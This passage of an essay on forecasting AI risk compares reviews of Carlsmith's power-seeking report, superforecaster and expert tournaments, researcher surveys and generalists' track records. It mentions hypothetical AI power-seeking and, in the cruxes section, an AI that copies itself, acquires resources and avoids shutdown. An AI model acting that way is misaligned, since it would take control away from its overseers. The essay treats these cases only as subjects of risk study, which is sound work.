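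The format seems to have affected at least two reviewers' estimates. Garfinkel was surprised by his own 0.4% and said he would have guessed closer to a couple of per cent. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% as his total, partly because he distrusted the multiplication. Soares merged the later premises and argued that the decomposition should run the other way, since humanity needs many things to go right to survive.

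This is a serious problem for the 5% estimate, but it explains much less of the disagreement. Thorstad and Kokotajlo estimated the same six probabilities, so even if the format had lowered everyone's total by a factor of five, they would still have been very far apart.

Shah tried the exercise without looking at Carlsmith's numbers. He reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3%, then raised it to about 4% because he thought he had given the fourth premise too low a probability. His estimate was close to Carlsmith's, but he wasn't a fresh reader, since Carlsmith thanked him for input on earlier stages of the project.

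### Superforecasters on the same premises

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the report to 21 superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate records in forecasting tournaments. Open Philanthropy paid for most of the project. The superforecasters first answered alone, then challenged each other on a shared platform, where others joined in, and made their final forecasts in May 2023.

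They put the overall risk at 1%, which looks like a milder version of Carlsmith's 5%. For each premise, the table shows the product of the median answers up to and including that premise.

| Premises that hold | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| First | 65% | 80% |
| First two | 52% | 72% |
| First three | 21% | 42% |
| First four | 14% | 10% |
| First five | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| All six | 5.1% | 0.2% |

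The superforecasters were twice as confident as Carlsmith that developers would be able to build these systems, would want to, and would find the safe ones much harder to make. But they gave the last three premises a combined probability about one-fiftieth of his, mostly because they expected people to contain the damage. They gave even the sixth premise, which is largely a question of ethics, only 40%, compared with his 95%.

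Their 1% estimate is about five times the 0.2% they would get by multiplying their probabilities for the premises. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the medians for each premise don't have to multiply to the median overall estimate. They also put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, half the probability they gave Carlsmith's first premise. The definitions differ, but Carlsmith wasn't sure the difference was large enough to explain the gap.

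He moved his estimate only somewhat toward theirs. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he didn't know how far to trust their raw numbers on questions this distant, and he already knew that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did. He admitted that their lower estimates had to be some evidence, because higher ones would have made him more confident.

Carlsmith also suspected that much of the disagreement was about how much weight to give each consideration, rather than which considerations mattered. Weights are harder to argue about, and he thought successful forecasters might have their biggest advantage in choosing them. If so, a superforecaster could publish a complete list of reasons and still leave out most of what makes the forecast good.

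### Invited review and journal review

The reviews of Carlsmith's report are unusually open, even by the standards of academic publishing. Outsiders can see less of the reviews of other generalist forecasts.

| | Carlsmith's report | Drafts of *AI 2027* | A typical journal article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewers | The author's employer | The authors | An editor |
| Whether readers know who they were | Mostly | Only in part | Usually not |
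| Who could refuse publication | The author and his employer | The authors | The editor |
| Whether readers can see the comments | Yes, with consent | No, for drafts in private documents | Usually not |

Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers itself, but it doesn't seem to have picked friendly ones, since some thought Carlsmith's number absurdly high and others thought it far too low. Garfinkel and Soares had given him input earlier, though, so not all the reviewers were new to the argument. A journal editor with the same twelve reviews would probably have published either a revised article or nothing, so readers wouldn't have seen the range of totals.

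An engineer who worked on Davidson's takeoff report recalled that its basic model and argument were in a spreadsheet by December 2021. Davidson then spent a year adding features, answering feedback and checking how well the results held up. The feedback may have improved the report a good deal, but most of it came after the central argument was in place.

Hundreds of people saw all or part of *AI 2027* in draft, and many commented on it over dozens of revisions, but most of the attention went to the story. The team sent the write-up of the timelines model to everyone who received the later drafts, but one member thought almost none of them had looked at it. The team also asked a few professional forecasters from FutureSearch to review the timelines, but mainly wanted their estimates for the inputs and didn't specifically ask about the model's structure. FutureSearch then became a co-author,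 which made its forecasters less useful as independent reviewers. Nobody raised the problems that titotal later found.

The claim that "hundreds of people reviewed it" was true of the story but had almost no bearing on the model. The authors could have prevented the confusion by listing which parts each reviewer had read and what each was asked to check.

Journal reviewers might not have done much better. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Sara Schroter and colleagues sent 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ three papers, each containing nine planted major errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training made little difference. At the rate for the first paper, two reviewers working independently would miss at least half of the major errors between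 them.

Those were errors of method in medical trials, and a trained reader can identify such errors with some confidence. Carlsmith's reviewers, however, mostly said what they believed about each premise and why. Journal review is not much better suited to that, even though an independent editor can refuse to publish.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, gave participants in its 2022 tournament much longer to discuss their reasoning than a written review does, where the reviewer gets one turn or perhaps two. Hadshar explains that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion about threats to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments,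 didn't materially change either group's forecasts. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

One participant later said that their group had barely argued and that most of the superforecasters hadn't engaged with the arguments in any depth. If that was common, the tournament provides little evidence on whether good arguments persuade people.

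The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The researchers also call the concerned group domain experts, though it included both AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some members of this group.

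The sceptics started by reading Karnofsky's essays on why this could be the most important century. Participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each of them also had a call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. Most of the sceptics also attended three sessions where they could question specialists in AI risk.

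| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median risk of AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Catastrophe here meant extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years that left fewer than a million people or almost no world economy. This is narrower than Carlsmith's definition, so the numbers aren't comparable with his.

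Even the small changes in estimates had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited something that sounds like an argument, a better understanding of how often other species had gone extinct after humans arrived. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

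Researchers have seen beliefs shift more in other projects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that no one's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run studies together and could point to the results, whereas the participants in the AI project could not run an experiment on what will happen by 2100.

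### Looking for questions that would settle it

The nearest substitute was a crux, a question that would be answered by 2030 and whose answer would change people's estimates for 2100. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, turned 33 into quick forecasts and studied four in more depth.

A good crux has to be both informative and reasonably likely to go either way. Suppose a concerned participant puts the risk at 25%. She thinks there is a 20% chance of some reassuring development by 2030, which would lower her estimate to 6.2%. Without it, her estimate would rise to 29.7%. The two possibilities have to average out to what she believes now:

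0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

To illustrate how informative the better questions were, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a sceptic who starts at 1% and has a crux that would raise his estimate to 3.4% if it happened and lower it to 0.4% if it didn't. At least half of the participants in each group had a question about this informative. Even if the sceptic's crux happened by 2030, his estimate would still be far below the concerned group's.

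One of the best questions for reducing the disagreement between the groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if there were such a finding, and the concerned group would worry less if years of progress went by without one. For a typical pair, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

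Economic effects and most measures of AI capability turned out to be weak cruxes, although people argue about them constantly. The concerned participants' most informative questions were mostly about whether researchers could make AI systems behave as intended, while the sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or of AI systems actually seeking power. One highly informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. That might be sensible, since trusted colleagues usually change their minds for a reason, but it also means that published reasoning may have to persuade a person's peers before it persuades that person.

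### Why the argument didn't bring them together

A critic of reasoning transparency could take these results as a failure. People had every opportunity to examine the arguments, yet their views changed little, so on this reading they can't have learned much from them.

People who weigh an argument in the same way can learn a great deal from it without coming closer together, because it doesn't remove the difference in where they started. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% and a concerned participant at 25% see a piece of evidence that both consider three times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. The sceptic's odds go from 1:999 to 3:999, or about 0.3%, and the concerned participant's go from 1:3 to 3:3, or 50%. Both have responded correctly to the evidence, but the gap between them has doubled from about 25 percentage points to about 50.

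This suggests a better test than convergence, which is whether people understood each other and could say what divided them. Rosenberg and colleagues found that both groups could summarise the other's arguments well. They also found a surprising amount of agreement:

- Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100.
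- Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance of some very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or a large fall in population or well-being, and the concerned group 40%.
- Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

Much of the dispute was therefore about how fast the world changes. The sceptics tended to assume that it changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. A funder who learns that her advisers disagree about how fast societies change can stop asking them for more detail about computer chips.

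The failure shouldn't be explained away completely, though. If the arguments had contained strong evidence that was new to the participants, both groups should have moved in the same direction, as in the example with the odds. They hardly moved, and mostly in response to the news. They may have already taken the main arguments into account, or, as the researchers also suggest, something other than reasons may have kept them from changing their views.

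Participants also disagreed about theoretical arguments with several steps. The concerned participants gave weight to such arguments, while the sceptics doubted that they were much use for forecasting. A sceptic of this kind would see each of Carlsmith's six carefully laid out premises as a reason to be suspicious. More transparency can't easily fix this disagreement, because the sceptic wants to know how often people who reason like this have turned out to be right.

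## Whether credentialed forecasters of AI have done better

Readers who reject a generalist's forecast usually rely on the opinions of people with better credentials instead. It is reasonable to ask how often people who reason like Carlsmith turn out to be right, but their record should be compared with that of credentialed forecasters, since transparent reasoning only has to be as reliable as credentials to substitute for them.

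### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock published the best-known evidence on expert forecasting in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about two decades, he collected some 82,000 probability estimates from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. They typically estimated how likely something was to increase, decrease or stay about the same. The average expert was roughly as accurate as someone who gave each outcome a one-in-three chance. Simple rules that extended recent trends did better. Specialists were hardly more accurate on their own subjects than experts from other fields who followed the news. Experts who explained events with one big idea did worse than those who combined many small ones.

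Tetlock and Barbara Mellers later ran the forecasting tournaments in which they identified the first superforecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 paper in which Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. The common claim that superforecasters beat American intelligence analysts by 30% is less impressive than it sounds, because the analysts' forecasts came from an internal prediction market, and it isn't clear how well its prices reflected the views of specialists.

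These findings are a good reason not to assume that a professor's AI forecast is accurate just because the professor knows the subject. They are weaker evidence for trusting generalists. Tetlock's experts easily beat undergraduates who had read a short briefing, so some knowledge helped. AI researchers can also test their systems every day, while a specialist on the Soviet Union might have waited years to learn whether a prediction was right. And a generalist whose forecast follows from a single theory of superintelligence closely resembles the experts who did worst.

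### What machine-learning researchers expected

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed machine-learning researchers four times since 2016. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the paper on the first survey was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017.

Grace's team collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, they emailed 19,874 researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues, and about 10% replied. After removing people they had invited by mistake, they analysed 1,580 responses.

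For the main question, researchers estimate the year by which there is a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They are told to assume that science continues without disruption. AI Impacts also asks when it will be possible to automate every occupation fully. Most of the figures below for 2022 and 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

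| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The latest survey's date for machines beating people at every task is 2042, but its date for machines doing every occupation is 2098. A journalist could report either as what the experts think. The two dates are hard to reconcile, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could presumably do every job. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. Grace's team don't know why the gap is so large, though they think differences in definition and wording may contribute.

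Changing a question's wording shifts the researchers' answers about as much as switching between Cotra's aggressive and conservative inputs shifts her median. Readers can at least use her spreadsheet to find out which assumption moved the date.

The forecast date for AI to be able to do every task has also become much earlier. In 2016, the estimate from 352 researchers was 2061, 45 years away. If that had been a good estimate, the wait should have shrunk to about 37 years by 2024, but researchers then expected only 18. Rewording probably doesn't explain the change, since AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all its questions as identical to those in the earlier surveys. The largest change came between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

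Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was 2050 in 2020 and 2040 in 2022, when the researchers' median was still 2059. The researchers have since moved towards her 2022 date. This mildly favours Cotra, the generalist, but her definition of transformative AI was different, and both sides may have been reacting to the same news. The shift will be evidence of her accuracy only if AI arrives around 2040.

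The researchers have already done badly on one narrower question. In December 2024, their median forecast for when AI would solve an important unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd (2026) points out in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that OpenAI's AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than forecast. Mathematicians may take several years to confirm the proof, but Todd also cites reports that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

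Grace's team warn that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the team sampled from. This makes peer-reviewed publication a weaker credential for this question, since a researcher with an excellent publication record may never have worked on the most capable systems, and the people who build those systems may not have published for years.

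### Domain experts and superforecasters on the same questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gives a more direct comparison, because domain experts and superforecasters answered the same questions. Besides extinction, the institute asked them about nearer events, and 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports how much probability each group had given to the progress that AI actually made:

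| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts did so less. Dividing the experts' probability for each outcome by the superforecasters' shows how much this difference should count. The ratio is 2.3 for MATH (21.4% ÷ 9.3%) and 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 for the other three questions. If the four questions were independent, multiplying the ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. But all four depended largely on whether language models would improve quickly, and if they amount to one question, the odds are only about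 3 to 1.

The experts' advantage also disappeared on green technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. Perhaps specialists tend to expect a lot from the technologies they study, which makes them look accurate only when those technologies advance quickly.

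Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering on their own subjects were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But the individual forecasters didn't beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, though it still didn't beat extending the trend. This is close to what Tetlock found. It partly supports the way generalists forecast AI, since much of their work is extending trends, though they still have to choose which trend to extend and for how long.

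The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In late 2025, it asked them about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33%, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

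A commenter on that post thought the miss looked worse than it was. The set had only 15 problems. The four leading models at the time of the survey had solved one each, but three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two more than that combined total. Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight of the 15 problems.

The panel again underestimated the pace of progress in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how far METR's 80% time horizon would reach by the end of the year, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. The superforecasters were no longer the more cautious group. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that they expect an eight-hour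 horizon by 2028, while the experts expect it by 2030.

Todd, who sits on the panel, thinks that the heads of AI companies made the opposite mistake but were wrong by less. He thinks anyone who had assumed that their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months to come true would have done pretty well. These are the people readers have the most obvious reason to discount, because of their commercial interests. Todd may be too generous to some of them. Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single human in 2025, a forecast that *2025 in AI predictions*, a retrospective on named people's forecasts, marks as mostly false.

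### How the generalists did

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), the *AI 2027* forecasters graded 15 of their own numerical predictions by how fast the world had moved relative to the scenario. Because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, they averaged the results within each category before combining the categories. This put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, lower than the plain average of all 15 (75%) or the median (84%).

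*AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and had the rapid rise to superintelligence begin about 21 months later, at the start of 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32 (21 ÷ 0.65), which puts the start in late 2027. The forecasters expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and after adjusting for this they got mid-2028.

The accuracy of the forecasts varied a lot. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion the forecasters had predicted. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. They also judged AI's contribution to research to be well behind schedule, mainly because they now think it started out smaller than they had assumed.

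How accurate the forecasters were on METR's time horizons depends on which of their predictions is used for comparison. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of their model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but 0.66 times as fast as the curve they had published, which the model didn't produce. They reported both numbers, but readers who had relied on the graph would have expected much faster progress than occurred.

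The grade has since gone up. In a reply to an outside review at Second Thoughts, one of the forecasters wrote that revenue had exceeded the scenario's figures by even more since the grading. By October 2026, Todd was quoting a later AI Futures Project update that put the overall pace at 70% to 90%. He added that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

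This is a respectable result for such an aggressive scenario, but it's hard to compare with a tournament score. Lifland told AXRP, Filan's interview podcast, that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that he saw value in working out specific possibilities in detail even when a particular one was unlikely. That is a good reason to write a scenario, but most of this one's predictions don't come with probabilities, so nobody can say how much a miss should count against it. The central claim, that AI could become superintelligent within about a year of automating coding, also remains untested.

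Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster rests largely on *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario about how AI would develop over the next five years. He wrote it in 2021, before he joined OpenAI. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then listed some exceptions. Kokotajlo had predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. He had also predicted a wave of AI propaganda that didn't arrive. Alexander was praising a co-author in a post that launched their joint project, so his verdict is more an endorsement than an independent assessment. However, Kokotajlo wrote the scenario before ChatGPT existed, and anyone can check its predictions against what happened.

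A larger test comes from AI Digest, a website that asked 421 people at around the start of 2025 to forecast that year's progress. Most were junior. About three-quarters claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

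| | Level when forecasting | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, security tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

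The forecasters were close on three of the benchmarks and too low on two. AI companies earned almost twice as much as they expected. The revenue figure they were given was several months old, but Epoch AI calculated that an updated one would have removed only part of the error. They also overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

Cotra's best-known report had badly underestimated algorithmic progress, but she came third out of the survey's 421 participants in predicting the next year of AI.

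Epoch AI wrote up the results with AI Digest and AI Futures Project, so the graders knew the people they were grading. But the questions had numerical answers, which gave the graders less room to be generous than Alexander had.

Todd is another generalist who published his reasoning and later scored his forecasts. In March 2025, he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing the companies' hype. For three of his five formal forecasts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the outcome fell within his stated range. In the other two, he predicted much slower progress than occurred. He explained that he hadn't known whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued.

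### Why the comparison is weak

On this record, it is hard to argue that credentialed forecasters have been clearly better than generalists at predicting AI. But the record doesn't show that they have been worse either, because the two groups mostly answered different questions. AI Digest's junior forecasters did very well, but its respondents were forecasting one year ahead from a recent score, while the 2022 tournament's experts were forecasting several years ahead, before ChatGPT was released. The researchers in AI Impacts' surveys have also moved their dates a lot, but that alone doesn't show that generalists would have done better.

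FrontierMath is one of the few benchmarks that both groups forecast. AI Digest's respondents gave a median forecast of 40% by the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right. Later in 2025, Todd told the institute's panel to expect 32% by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, so the typical panellist expected a lower score than AI Digest's respondents did, even with an extra year. This favours the AI Digest respondents, but it is only one benchmark, and the two surveys may have counted different scores.

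The groups also overlap. Most of AI Digest's respondents had worked or studied in AI, and the institute counts policy researchers among its experts. A clean test would put the same questions on the same day to people with doctorates in machine learning and to generalists without them. It would also record who had published their reasoning, which none of these studies did.

A forecaster can also predict benchmark scores correctly and still be wrong about what they mean. Epoch AI points out that Lifland expects AGI much sooner than Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, partly because Erdil considers benchmarks a poorer guide to AGI than Lifland does. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to match humans at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so a year of benchmark results couldn't show which view was right.

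Forecasters also tend to attract attention after their predictions come true. Suppose 200 people each publish ten predictions that are no better than coin tosses. Each person has an 11 in 1,024 chance of getting at least nine right, so about two of the 200 would do so by luck. Kokotajlo's scenario was much more detailed than ten such predictions, and luck alone is unlikely to explain its accuracy. But nobody has collected every similar forecast from 2021, including forgotten ones, to see how unusual his was. Some well-informed people may have expected much the same and never written it down.

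*AI 2027* avoids part of this problem because Kokotajlo was already known as a forecaster when he published it, and it predicted specific events by specific dates. Its 65% grade is better evidence than Alexander's praise for the 2021 scenario, though less impressive.

### What a track record adds

Readers can learn how often a forecaster is right from a long list of scored predictions, but not from a doctorate or published reasoning. Scoring also tests the parts of a forecast that nobody wrote down. Carlsmith suspected that good forecasters are mainly better at weighing considerations, and outsiders have almost no way to detect that skill except by scoring predictions.

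Comparing forecasters requires a long list of predictions. Suppose one forecaster is right 80% of the time and another 60%. Over 15 predictions, they should get about 12 and nine right, but luck will typically move each total by nearly two, so the worse forecaster will sometimes win. Over 100 predictions, the expected totals are 80 and 60, and luck typically moves each by only four or five. The predictions also need to be reasonably independent, and seven forecasts about computing power are not. Each forecaster also has to publish all their predictions in advance, because otherwise they could leave out the failures.

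In September 2026, an AI system for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest in forecasting events such as new laws. AI systems also took second and fifth place. These systems are an extreme case of forecasting without credentials, since they have no degrees or posts. They can explain their reasoning, but people take them seriously because of their scores. According to Hindustan Times, developers can also test a system on past events by giving it only the information available beforehand, then change its instructions and try again. A human forecaster who already knows what happened can't do this, so people have to wait for new events to build their records.

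The main difficulty with transformative AI is that the forecasts that matter cover decades, while those that have been scored cover months or a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their views about long-term risks. A good record on next year's benchmarks is therefore a reason to trust someone's forecasts for the year after, but there is little evidence so far that it predicts accuracy about 2050.

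More of the institute's questions will resolve in 2030. For one of them, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and the domain experts gave 9%. The institute also plans to test whether people who forecast well over five to eight years see the longer-term risks differently from the rest.
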